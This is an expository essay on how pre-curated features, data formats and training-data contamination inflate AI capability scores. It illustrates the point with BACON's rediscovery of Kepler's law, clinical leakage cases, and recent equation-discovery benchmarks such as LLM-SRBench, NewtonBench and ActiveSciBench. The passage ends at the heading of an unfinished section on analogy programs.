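# Pre-curated features and data leakage as sources of inflated AI capability scores

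## How a test can give away its answer

A capability test measures what an AI system can do by setting it problems and counting how many it gets right. The count reflects the system's ability only if the system did the hard part of each problem itself, and quite often someone else has done some of it. The person who built the test may have picked out the variables that matter, or arranged the data so that the pattern is already visible. The developers may have trained the system on text that contains the answers. Researchers discuss these flaws under several names, including data leakage and benchmark contamination, and the resulting scores usually overstate the system's ability.

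Most capability tests today are benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and scoring rules that a research community takes to represent some task or ability and uses to compare models. The paper covers about 100 publications that criticise benchmarking, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are meant to help regulators decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

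### What a score claims

Anyone who reports a capability score claims that a system performed a particular piece of reasoning or discovery, under stated conditions, with a certain rate of success. That reasoning or discovery is the *target inference*, the step that the test's designers want to measure. Nobody observes it directly. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that people present benchmark results as direct measurements, but that inferring a capability from a score already presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means.

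*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into the phenomenon (the ability of interest), the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim someone makes from the result. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A newspaper reader sees the name of the phenomenon and a percentage. Any help the test gives the model is in the task, which few people examine.

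### Four ways for help to get in

Suppose a system is given measurements from a school pendulum experiment and asked what law they follow. A pendulum 25 centimetres long takes about one second to swing out and back, a one-metre pendulum about two, and a four-metre pendulum about four. This time is called the period, and the law is that its square is proportional to the pendulum's length. The system is meant to infer this law from the data.

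The *features*, which are the inputs the tester supplies, can give away part of the answer. A real laboratory notebook might include the weight of the bob, its colour, the air temperature, the width of the swing and other details. If the table has only two columns, length and period, someone has already decided which variables matter. A *pre-curated feature* is an input variable, excerpt or description that someone selected or computed using knowledge of the answer.

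The *format*, or how the tester encodes the data supplied, can also give away the answer. If the tester replaces the period with its square, the two columns become proportional, and a system that can only fit straight lines will find the law. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. The AIME, a school competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a benchmark that reuses those problems has the same easy numbers. A good score on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

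Examples shown to the system before the test can also give away the answer. Suppose the tester begins with a weight bouncing on a spring, squares the period, divides by the mass, and points out that the result is constant. The system can then solve the pendulum problem by repeating the same steps with a different column of data.

The last route is *leakage through training data*. The pendulum law is in every physics textbook, and a system trained on textbooks could write it down without looking at any measurements. Leakage is called *contamination* when the training data contained test items or their solutions. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and they point out that memorised fragments of an answer, or closely related material, can also undermine a result.

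In all of these versions the system writes down the same correct law. A grader who sees only the output cannot tell them apart.

Tests for people can also give away their answers. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for extraneous clues in a question's wording or layout that let some people answer correctly without the skill being tested. He also included familiar material, such as a sight-reading exam in which the musician already knows the piece.

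### Whether the system was entitled to the information

Every test supplies some information, so help alone is weak evidence of leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) provides the usual dividing line, defining leakage as information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". For capability scores, *leakage* is information in the training data or test inputs that would not be available in the same form when someone uses the system in the situation the score is supposed to describe. The form matters because, although anyone who has the period can compute its square, a test that supplies the square removes the need to think of doing so.

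Whether an input gives away the answer depends on what the model is claimed to do. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) criticises a study that set out to predict which patients would develop hypertension within a year. The study's inputs included the use of drugs against hypertension. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) explains that the model would not have this information for a new patient, and that if a doctor does know the patient takes such drugs, the prediction is trivial.

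A prescription for hypertension is good evidence when the task is to find patients in a hospital's records who already have the condition, rather than to predict who will develop it. *Predicting hypertension onset from longitudinal electronic health records with deep learning* describes a procedure for finding existing cases. It counts a patient as a case if the records contain at least two of three things: repeated high blood pressure readings, a diagnosis code, and a prescription for hypertension. The procedure can use the prescription because it is already in the records when the procedure runs.

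In a third study, the same information defines the outcome. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* followed 13,519 men who were free of hypertension in 2014 and counted a man as a new case if pharmacy records showed that he had received the drugs. There were 1,310 new cases. The models reached an AUC of about 0.77 using what was known at the start. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, and guessing gives 0.5. If the researchers had included the later pharmacy records, the models' inputs would have contained the answer.

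Whether a feature counts as leakage depends on what the model is claimed to do, so two sources that seem to disagree can both be right. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) calls it "perfectly legitimate" to diagnose an illness from the measurements that define it. For early prediction, *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) counts any feature from the diagnostic criteria as direct leakage.

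Kapoor and Narayanan say that judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field and can be highly specific to the problem, which is why they ask researchers to argue for each feature. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, adds that an illegitimate feature is more likely to be included when there are many features, because nobody can check them all closely. This difficulty is extreme for large language models, which are trained on far too much text for anyone to check closely.

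### How much a hint is worth

Sometimes it is possible to put a number on the help. Go back to the full notebook and suppose that it records 20 quantities for each pendulum, two of which obey a law. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the possibilities, and log₂ 190 is about 7.6, so a tester who names the right pair removes about 7.6 bits of search before the system starts. Smaller hints remove less:

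| What the tester does | Pairs left | Search removed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies all 20 quantities | 190 | 0 bits |
| Deletes 10 irrelevant quantities | 45 | 2.1 bits |
| Names one of the two that matter | 19 | 3.3 bits |
| Names both | 1 | 7.6 bits |

After that, the system still has to find the form of the law. Suppose it considers only laws in which the two quantities, each raised to a power of one, two or three, have a constant ratio or a constant product. Each pair of quantities then has 14 possible laws, and choosing among them takes 3.8 bits. On these assumptions, a tester who hands over the two columns has done two thirds of the search. This calculation is relevant to BACON, the 1970s program that "rediscovered" Kepler's third law.

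The figure of 7.6 bits depends on its assumptions. It treats all 190 pairs as equally likely, but a system that knows some physics would try length and period early. If it already gave the right pair a probability of one half, naming that pair would provide only one bit. The figure also depends on someone's choice to list 20 quantities. With 100, there would be 4,950 pairs and 12.3 bits, and in actual research nobody gives the scientist a complete list. The number of bits also doesn't measure difficulty, since a computer can run through 190 pairs almost instantly.

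In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured how far leaks move the score, using 600 paired comparisons between a clean procedure and a leaky one on eight datasets with three standard kinds of model. One of the leaks is close to a pre-curated feature. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and then kept the 25 columns that best predicted the outcome. When the selection used the test cases' answers as well as the training data, the AUC rose by 1.93 points on average (a point is 0.01), because some noise columns match the test answers by chance and the selection keeps them. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data added 1.52 points. Including the test cases when rescaling the data or filling in missing values breaks the same rule, but it doesn't use their answers, and it changed the AUC by almost nothing.

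These averages are modest, partly because several of the datasets were so easy that a clean model scored close to the maximum. On a small synthetic dataset, the selection leak added 5.11 points. Sharma also found that the leak raised the scores of simpler models by about 2.5 points, but those of random forests, which can ignore many useless columns, by only 0.74. So readers can't apply a standard correction to a leaky score.

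### An accurate score and an inflated claim

Suppose a system finds the law in 90 of 100 two-column tables. It is accurate to say that the system finds the relation between two given quantities nine times in ten. Saying that it "discovers physical laws from data" overstates the result, because discovery includes deciding which quantities to relate, and the system never had to do that.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a "construct" is something no one can observe directly, such as verbal ability. Messick insisted that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. The pendulum case requires this distinction because the same 90 percent can support one claim but not another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the more theoretical a conclusion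 drawn from a score is, the more conditions have to hold for it to follow.

Claims about AI capability often go beyond what was measured. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of people who claim "mathematical reasoning" when they measured accuracy at answering maths problems. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

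One way to check whether a test measures what its label claims is to see which other tests rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing. Such correlations are a good reason to distrust a test's label, though they can't show what the test does measure.

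The easiest remedy is to write the claim down first. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks evaluators to state their claim before they weigh the evidence, and to say whether it concerns a criterion (a performance that people can observe) or a construct. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, likewise tells testers to define the construct precisely and in advance, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

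### When curation lowers a score

Curation can also make a problem impossible, as when a tester wrongly thinks length is irrelevant and deletes that column. Messick's counterpart to irrelevant easiness is irrelevant difficulty, as when a history exam is so hard to read that poor readers who know their history lose marks. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format that can itself be hard for models, so a system may solve the problem and still lose the mark. NAAIMES warns that testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one. A single test can make a problem easier in some ways and harder in others, and inspection alone won't show which effect is larger.

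To find out whether a test gives away its answer, testers change it and run it again. In a *graded-disclosure test*, they run the same task several times with increasing amounts of help and see where the score rises. For example, they might give the system a table with 20 columns, then ten, then two, then two with the period already squared. A *partial-input baseline* is the system's score after testers remove a part of the question that it should need. If the system still states the pendulum law when it has the column headings but no measurements, it didn't get the law from the data. A *distractor* is an irrelevant variable, file or document, such as the colour of the bob, that testers add so that the system has to select what is relevant. A *matched negative* is a nearly identical item with the opposite correct answer, such as a repaired version of a faulty piece of code, or the same table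 with the periods shuffled so that there is no law to find. A system that reports a law for both the original and the shuffled table hasn't shown that it can detect one.

The pendulum exercise is also a *known-answer test*, meaning its designers know the correct answer before any system attempts it. This makes grading easy, but it also means that whoever made the table knew which two columns to keep.

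## BACON, Kepler's third law and today's equation-discovery benchmarks

BACON was a family of computer programs that looked for laws in tables much like the two-column pendulum table. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow worked on them from 1978 to 1990. The programs were named after Francis Bacon, the philosopher of induction (reasoning from particular observations to a general law). One of the laws BACON found was Kepler's third, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to orbit once. The ratio D³/P² is the same for every planet.

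Simon, Langley and Bradshaw argued in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981) that scientific discovery needs no theory of its own, because the methods people use on ordinary puzzles are enough. In support, they offered BACON as a set of processes that "actually make scientific discoveries" when run. The target inference is therefore the discovery of a law, and whether BACON performed it depends on how much of the discovery was already in the data tables it was given.

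### How BACON.1 reached the law

Simon and colleagues describe the few rules that the fourth version, BACON.4, uses. If a column has the same value in every row, the program reports a law. If two columns rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. It then applies the same rules to the new column along with the original ones.

BACON.1, the first version, worked on three imaginary planets. The first two columns of numbers are the input, and the program computed the rest:

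| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON.1 divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P. The product, D³/P², equals 1 for all three planets, which is Kepler's third law.

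The program did some inference, since its rules don't mention planets and nobody told it to try a cube and a square. Counted the same way as for the pendulum, Kepler's law is one of 14 possibilities. But somebody else had chosen D and P, and the numbers obeyed the law perfectly because BACON's makers had contrived them to fit, as they admit in their 1987 book on the programs.

The 1981 paper has a more realistic table, with six real planets and periods in days. Simon and colleagues describe it as data that Kepler "might have" gathered. But D³/P², recomputed from the printed distances and periods, is 7.500 millionths for five of the planets and 7.496 millionths for Earth. Measurements don't agree that closely, so someone probably calculated one column from the other.

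The tidiness of the data probably didn't help much. With Kepler's own 1618 distances in place of the printed ones, the ratio runs from 7.42 for Saturn to 7.55 for Mercury, a spread of under two percent. BACON.4 could ignore small amounts of noise, and no earlier column is close to constant (D/P changes by a factor of five between Mercury and Saturn). With a tolerance of a percent or so, the program would still have stopped at the right place. The choice of columns is a more serious concern.

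### The law of refraction, with the sines supplied

Light bends when it passes from air into water. If the angles at which it arrives and continues are measured from a line perpendicular to the surface, the ratio of their sines is the same however steeply the light arrives. BACON.4 found this law of refraction too, but Simon and colleagues state that "the data given BACON.4 are the sines of the angles."

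Supplying sines in the table helps more than choosing its columns. Light arriving at 30, 45 and 60 degrees continues in water at about 22.1, 32.1 and 40.6 degrees. If the table held these angles instead, dividing each incoming angle by the matching angle in water would give 1.36, 1.40 and 1.48, which isn't constant, and no further multiplying or dividing would produce a sine. With the sines already in the table, a single division gives a constant ratio.

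*Models of Scientific Discovery*, a critique by Heeffer, a historian of science at Ghent University, reprints the nine rows of data that BACON.4 received. Each row gives an angle's sine in a vacuum and its sine in a second medium. In three rows the second "sine" is greater than 1, which is impossible for any angle. Evidently someone chose a ratio and calculated the column from it instead of measuring the values.

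BACON's makers knew about the objection. In a note in the 1987 book, they concede that they "simply told the system to examine the sines," and promise that the next version, BACON.5, will reach the sine term by itself. According to Heeffer, BACON.5 was given the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, the hypotenuse and the side opposite the angle, whose ratio is the sine. Heeffer treats this as equivalent to supplying the sine, which is a bit harsh, since the program now had to form the ratio. But forming the ratio was the easy part, as Kepler's own attempt at the problem shows.

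Kepler worked on refraction in a 1604 book. He drew a diagram of a light ray entering water at three angles and guessed that some segment belonging to the incoming ray kept a fixed ratio to some segment belonging to the refracted one. Heeffer lists eleven such guesses, all of which Kepler rejected, some by geometry and some because they disagreed with the refraction tables he had. His general idea was correct and the right pair of segments was in his diagram, but he missed the law because he never tried that pair. BACON.5 was given segments that somebody had already picked.

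### The criticism of 1992

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* that much of artificial intelligence skipped high-level perception by starting from descriptions a person had written by hand. High-level perception is their term for how people turn a mess of information into a description they can reason about. Their two main examples of programs that skipped it were BACON and a program for drawing analogies.

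Harkness, in *Salient Sentence Summary*, quotes the central passage about Kepler. According to the passage, Kepler had so many kinds of data, and so many ways to read them, that giving a program two neat columns amounts to "20-20 hindsight". On this view, BACON works only with "hand-picked, pre-structured data" and never faces the problems that Kepler, Galileo or Ohm did. The passage is an early and quite exact description of a pre-curated feature.

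Chalmers and colleagues considered the objection that BACON could be one module in a larger system, with another module preparing the tables. They answered that perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle. Kepler's work on refraction gives this some support, because he went back to his diagram for another pair of lines after each failure, choosing descriptions and testing laws together. But one episode can't establish a claim as strong as "even in principle". The criticism of BACON's score holds even if perception can be separated, because people rather than the program chose the description in these runs.

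### What the historical data would have done

Simon and colleagues said they gave BACON.4 the same sorts of data that scientists of the time had. Heeffer checked this claim for refraction and Kepler's third law, and concluded that it was wrong in both cases.

The case is strong for refraction. For centuries the main source was a set of tables Ptolemy compiled in the second century. For light passing from air into water, he gives 8 degrees of refraction for 10 degrees of incidence, 15.5 for 20, 22.5 for 30, and so on up to 50 for 80. The increments shrink by exactly half a degree each time, from 7.5 to 7 to 6.5 and so on. Real refraction angles don't change this regularly. Heeffer attributes the regularity to ancient astronomers' habit of building tables from steadily changing increments, so the "observations" already contained an arithmetic pattern. A quadratic formula fits every entry exactly,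 so a program given the historical data would have found the quadratic and missed the sine law. Curation here leads towards a wrong answer, the opposite of its effect in BACON.4.

Kepler's third law is a weaker case. Heeffer's comparison shows that the distances BACON.3 used were nearly identical to those of Kepler and of Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler inherited. For Jupiter, the three figures are 5.199, 5.200 and 5.202 times Earth's distance from the Sun. The objection therefore has to rest on other grounds, and Heeffer raises two, a rival formula and a suspicious "slope".

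The rival formula is for the three imaginary planets. Heeffer points out that

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

also gives periods of 1, 8 and 27 at distances of 1, 4 and 9. It does. Heeffer calls it simpler than Kepler's law, asks why BACON.1 didn't find it, and answers that the program's makers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law.

There is less in this than it seems. A quadratic has three adjustable numbers, so one will pass through any three points with different distances, whatever law produced them. Kepler's law has only one adjustable number and still fits all three. Real planets separate the two formulas at once. In this table distances are in units of Earth's distance, and periods are in years:

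| Planet | D | Observed period | Kepler's law | Heeffer's quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 | −0.024 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 0.616 | 0.522 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 | 1.985 |
| Jupiter | 5.199 | 11.86 | 11.85 | 11.72 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 29.46 | 29.46 | 29.60 |

The quadratic does surprisingly well for Jupiter and Saturn, but it has Mercury finishing its orbit about nine days before it starts.

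Heeffer is right about a related point, however. BACON.1 could only multiply and divide, and this restriction helped it find Kepler's law. It could never have proposed the quadratic, and three points would not have been enough to choose between the two formulas if it had. The restriction was probably not tailored to Kepler in particular. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reports that the third version also found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration, which are also mostly products and ratios of powers. It seems fairer to call the restriction an assumption that laws look like the ones in physics textbooks, which is also where BACON's makers got the laws they tested it on.

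### Whether the slope gives the law away

In its run on the real planets, BACON.3 combined each planet's distance with a number called its slope, s, whereas BACON.1 had used the period. Heeffer says the slope already contains the relation the program is supposed to find. If that were true, the run would be worthless as a test.

The slope s is the number of degrees a planet travels around the Sun in a day, or 360/P, where P is the planet's period in days. Earth's is 0.986 (360/365.26) and Mercury's is about 4.09 (360/88). The slope includes the period but not the distance D, so the program still needs three steps to find a constant. Since s falls as D rises, it multiplies them to get Ds. Ds also falls as D rises, so it multiplies by D again to get D²s, which rises. It then multiplies Ds by D²s to get D³s², which is constant.

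Misprints in Heeffer's tables have obscured this. The last column of the BACON.3 table is headed D³s instead of D³s², and the last column of the BACON.1 table is headed D³/P instead of D³/P². (The D/P column of the BACON.1 table is also wrong. It contains 0.500, 0.707 and 0.866, which are the sines from the refraction table.) Heeffer assumed the heading D³s was correct, noticed that Earth's value should then be 0.986 instead of the printed 0.971, and attributed the difference to BACON's tolerance for noise. The correct exponent removes the difference, because 0.986 squared is 0.972. The other planets come to between 0.968 and 0.972, except Saturn, which comes to 0.945 only because the table rounds its slope to 0.033.

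So the slope doesn't reveal the law, but BACON.3 did get help from the data it used to calculate each slope, a series of angles between the planet and a fixed star as seen from the Sun. Astronomers can't measure these angles directly. They have to work them out from positions observed from a moving Earth, which requires a model of the solar system with the Sun at the center. Kepler had such a model in 1618, so the angles are fair inputs if the claim is that BACON reproduced the last step of his reasoning, but they are a great deal of help if the claim is that it derived the law from observations of the night sky.

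Heeffer also argues that Kepler didn't find the law by induction from data, since Kepler's habit was to start from a mathematical harmony and look for planets to match it. Heeffer may well be right, but he admits that nobody knows exactly how Kepler came to the idea. Kepler gave only the dates. He conceived the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a calculation, and came back to it on 15 May, when it agreed with what he called his seventeen years of labour on Brahe's observations. Heeffer reads this as seventeen years of having the data and not seeing the law, though some of that labour presumably went into producing the data.

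### The defence: induction is one step among many

Simon and colleagues had already answered much of this criticism. "There is no unitary activity called 'scientific discovery'," they wrote. Scientists also design experiments, invent instruments, gather data, and form and test theories. BACON.4 models finding a regularity in a body of data, and other programs would have to model the rest. In their 1987 book, Simon and colleagues guess that finding regularities takes 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. Heeffer thinks even 1 percent is too high, because scientists so rarely discover quantitative laws.

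If the claim is only about that step, two clean columns are a legitimate input, and the remaining question is whether the step is hard enough to be worth testing. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, tried it on people. They gave 14 subjects the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers represented, and recorded the subjects as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. The subjects' search methods resembled BACON's.

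This is good evidence that choosing the columns still leaves part of the discovery to be made, since most people given both columns failed. It is weaker evidence for BACON's ability, because a step that is hard for people, such as repeatedly dividing columns, can be easy for a computer. The subjects also knew, as Kepler did not, that there was a law to find and that it involved these two quantities.

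BACON could also handle more than two columns. Langley says that BACON.3 could discover and ignore irrelevant variables. That ability would have answered a good part of the 1992 criticism if the planetary table had included such variables, and adding columns for each planet's brightness and colour would have taken almost no work.

The defence supports the modest claim, but not the statement that the programs "actually make scientific discoveries", because people did some of the necessary steps for them.

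### Equations a language model has already read

Qin and Simon could hide the source of their data by leaving off the labels. This would work much less well with a large language model, because both Kepler's law and the planets' periods appear many times in its training text. Researchers who now test equation discovery therefore face the risk that the model has memorized the answer, as well as the risk that the designers have picked the variables, as they did for BACON.

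The second problem arose in what had been the standard test, a set of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures that the AI Feynman project assembled in 2020. The set was designed for programs that search through formulas and were not trained on physics texts. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the set and tracked its error over successive attempts. The error fell sharply within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would have lowered it gradually, so they concluded that the model was reciting the equations from memory.

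Their replacement has 239 problems. Of these, 111 start from the Feynman equations but ask for a different quantity. For example, a textbook gives a pendulum's period in terms of its length and the strength of gravity. A new problem might give the period and length and ask for gravity, so the formula no longer works in its familiar form. Shojaee and colleagues kept the rearranged equations about as complicated as the originals and removed any that a model could solve without seeing the data. The other 128 problems add an invented term to a known law from chemistry, biology, physics or materials science, such as the equation for how a reaction slows.

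The rearranged equations were much harder for the systems than originals of the same complexity, probably because the systems had memorized the originals. However, solving for another variable can also produce awkward square roots and denominators, which add difficulty that a count of symbols doesn't capture.

The benchmark also has a partial-input baseline, in which the model gets a description of the problem but no data. GPT-4o-mini, the best of three models, found 7.2% of the rearranged equations this way. With data, and a program that let it revise its guesses up to a thousand times, it found 31.5%. The measure is symbolic accuracy, the share of answers with the right form, regardless of the values of the constants. The data did matter, but the model still found around a fifth as many equations without it. On the invented laws, the baseline score was zero in three of the four subjects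 and 4.5% in physics.

Shojaee and colleagues report a best result of 28.1% on the invented laws, but that figure is for materials science alone. The best system scores about 13.5% when their results are weighted by the number of problems in each subject. All of these scores come from small models from 2023 and 2024, so they are not a reliable guide to what current models can do.

LLM-SRBench is no advance on BACON on the question the 1992 critics asked, because someone else has still selected the variables the model works with. Each problem supplies the variables, their names and an explanation of what they mean. The benchmark includes this information because language models need some of it to use their scientific knowledge.

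### Altered laws and chosen experiments

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) went further to prevent models from relying on memory. It altered the mathematical form of 12 known physical laws, including those for gravity, refraction and radioactive decay, so that a model that reproduces the original law gets the answer wrong. For example, gravity might fall off with the cube of distance instead of the square, with the units of the constant adjusted to keep the equation consistent. One or two such changes make an "easy" law, and further changes make medium and hard ones, for a total of 108 laws.

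They also stopped giving the system a ready-made dataset. In the simplest gravity task, the system chooses two masses and a distance, the simulator returns a force, and the system decides what to try next. Two harder settings place the same law inside a larger experiment, such as a body in orbit, where the system can't observe the force directly. The system receives the experiment's other equations and has to work backwards to the law. Each of the 108 laws appears in all three settings, which makes 324 tasks.

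GPT-5 did best of the 11 models tested, with 75.9% symbolic accuracy overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 65.4%. The comparison between settings is more informative, because the settings give the model different amounts of help in isolating the law. On the same hard laws, GPT-5 scored 87.5% when it could measure the law's output directly, 64.6% inside the simple system and 40.3% inside the complex one. Isolating the relevant relationship for the model raised its score by up to 47 points, though some of this difference must come from the extra algebra that the complex setting requires.

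Zheng and colleagues also added noise to the measurements. The smallest noise level they used, 0.0001, cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 percent. This is a reason to be wary of testing on noiseless data, a habit that goes back to BACON's three imaginary planets. The main NewtonBench scores are for noiseless measurements, and researchers still run the benchmark that way. One example is *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, a November 2026 paper that uses much newer models.

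Altering a law can also make a test unfair by pushing scores too low. If a task asks about two masses and a distance, a model that knows physics is likely to give Newton's formula even though the law has been changed. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in a task about an oscillating system with an unusual damping term, where language models working alone gave the textbook formula for simple oscillation and left the damping out. A scientist who met a real anomaly would have the same bias, so perhaps this belongs in the test. But a low score can then come from weak reasoning, strong recall of the textbook law, or both, and the score alone can't separate them.

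The same experiments contain a modern counterpart to Heeffer's quadratic. PySR, a conventional program that searches for formulas, matched the numbers in 74.5% of the NewtonBench tasks but found the right form of law in only 24.1%. In one case it added a sine term that wasn't in the law. Checking Mercury was enough to show that the quadratic fitted to BACON's three points was wrong, and some current tests include a similar check. For its invented laws, LLM-SRBench tests systems on data from outside the range they have seen.

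NewtonBench still preselects the variables. Its gravity task provides two masses and a distance, and all three belong in the answer.

### Distractors

Kabra and colleagues built ActiveSciBench to change this. Its chemistry half has 57 tasks, each with a simulated reaction that an enzyme speeds up. The system can set seven inputs: the concentrations of the main substrate (the substance the enzyme acts on), a second substrate, an inhibitor and the product, plus the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. It gets back the speed of the reaction and has to find the formula. Only some of the inputs appear in the formula, and the system isn't told which. Seven inputs have 127 non-empty subsets, so naming the right one for the system would save it up to seven bits of search, nearly as much as the tester saves it by picking two pendulum columns out of 20.

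The other half has 45 tasks about networks of genes that switch one another on and off. The system perturbs genes, observes how the rest respond, and has to draw the network. These tasks have no formula to recite, and a complete answer needs every link with the right direction and sign.

GPT-4o-mini working alone scored zero on both halves. In chemistry it tended to produce a plausible textbook formula without checking whether each input affected the result. The researchers' system, which uses the same model to propose several rival laws and then picks experiments for which those laws predict different results, found 35.1% of the formulas and 31.1% of the networks. A statistical method for choosing experiments, with no language model, found 31.6% of the formulas, including more of the easy ones than the researchers' system but none of the hard ones.

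The evidence doesn't show that the distractors brought GPT-4o-mini's score down to zero. On its own, the model scored only 6.5% on NewtonBench, where all the variables are relevant, so its score had little room to drop. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and in the kinds of law they test. The zeros are weak evidence about stronger models, since GPT-5 scored 75.9% on NewtonBench. Measuring the distractors' effect would require running the same 57 reactions twice, once with all seven inputs and once with only those that matter.

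The benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who selects the variables | What prevents recall | Who chooses the experiments | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SRBench, rearranged | 111 | Designers | Unfamiliar forms of known laws | Designers | 31.5% |
| LLM-SRBench, invented | 128 | Designers | Invented terms | Designers | About 13.5% |
| NewtonBench | 324 | Designers | Altered laws | System | 75.9% |
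| ActiveSciBench, chemistry | 57 | System, from seven | Unusual combinations of mechanisms | System | 35.1% |
| ActiveSciBench, gene networks | 45 | System | Hidden networks | System | 31.1% |

The scores come from different models, so the last column doesn't rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The scores also depend on what counts as success. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) builds on the chemistry tasks but scores predictions for new experiments, so a system can get credit for accurate predictions even if its formula has the wrong form.

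Other recent benchmarks make it easier to see which kind of help matters. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls how much prior knowledge the system receives about a physics problem. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) hides a force law in a simulated world and runs the task in two modes that differ only in the choice of experiments, so any gap between the scores must come from that choice. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places the system in a room of movable balls where one physical law has changed. The room also contains a grey tile that does nothing, as a distractor. A version of the room with ordinary physics throughout serves as a matched negative.

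None of this fully answers the 1992 complaint about where descriptions come from. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) make nearly the same complaint about current systems, that people still state the question, supply the variables and fix the objective. They are promoting their own system, which is meant to do better, but their point that a fixed representation can't express a variable it leaves out is hard to dispute. In the enzyme tasks, a system can decide that acidity is irrelevant, but it can't decide that the seven inputs are the wrong ones and ask to measure an eighth.

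## Analogy tests in which the format does the perceiving

In 1992, Chalmers and colleagues criticised both BACON and the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), an analogy program that compares two situations. Somebody first has to describe both situations in a formal language, and that description may already contain most of the analogy, which is the same worry that BACON's two columns raise. The dispute returned thirty years later, when language models began solving visual puzzles that researchers had typed out as digits. By then, researchers could also show a model the same puzzle as a picture and compare the scores.

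### How the Structure-Mapping Engine finds a match

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program based on Gentner's theory that analogies match relations rather than appearances. One example compares the solar system with Rutherford's model of the hydrogen atom. In the solar system description, the sun is heavier and hotter than the planet and attracts it, and the attraction and the difference in mass together cause the planet to revolve around the sun. In the atom description, the nucleus is heavier than the electron and attracts it, and the electron revolves around the nucleus. Each fact is a relation with slots, such as ATTRACTS(sun, planet). A causal fact has other facts in its slots, so the relations are nested.

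SME starts by pairing statements that have the same relation name, though quantities inside them, such as mass and temperature, can differ. It then drops inconsistent pairs. An object can have only one partner, and if two statements match, the contents of their slots must match in the same order. SME merges the remaining pairs into the largest mappings it can and scores them, favouring connected systems of relations over isolated facts. Finally, it copies into the second description anything that belongs to the matched structure in the first but is missing from the second.

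SME found three mappings between the solar system and the atom. The best scored 6.03 and paired the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. SME inferred from this mapping that the attraction and the difference in mass cause the electron to revolve. The second, which scored 4.04, paired the same objects but matched the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass. That match yielded nothing further because nothing else in the solar system description depended on temperature. The third scored 1.87 and paired the sun with the electron.

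### How much the coding decides

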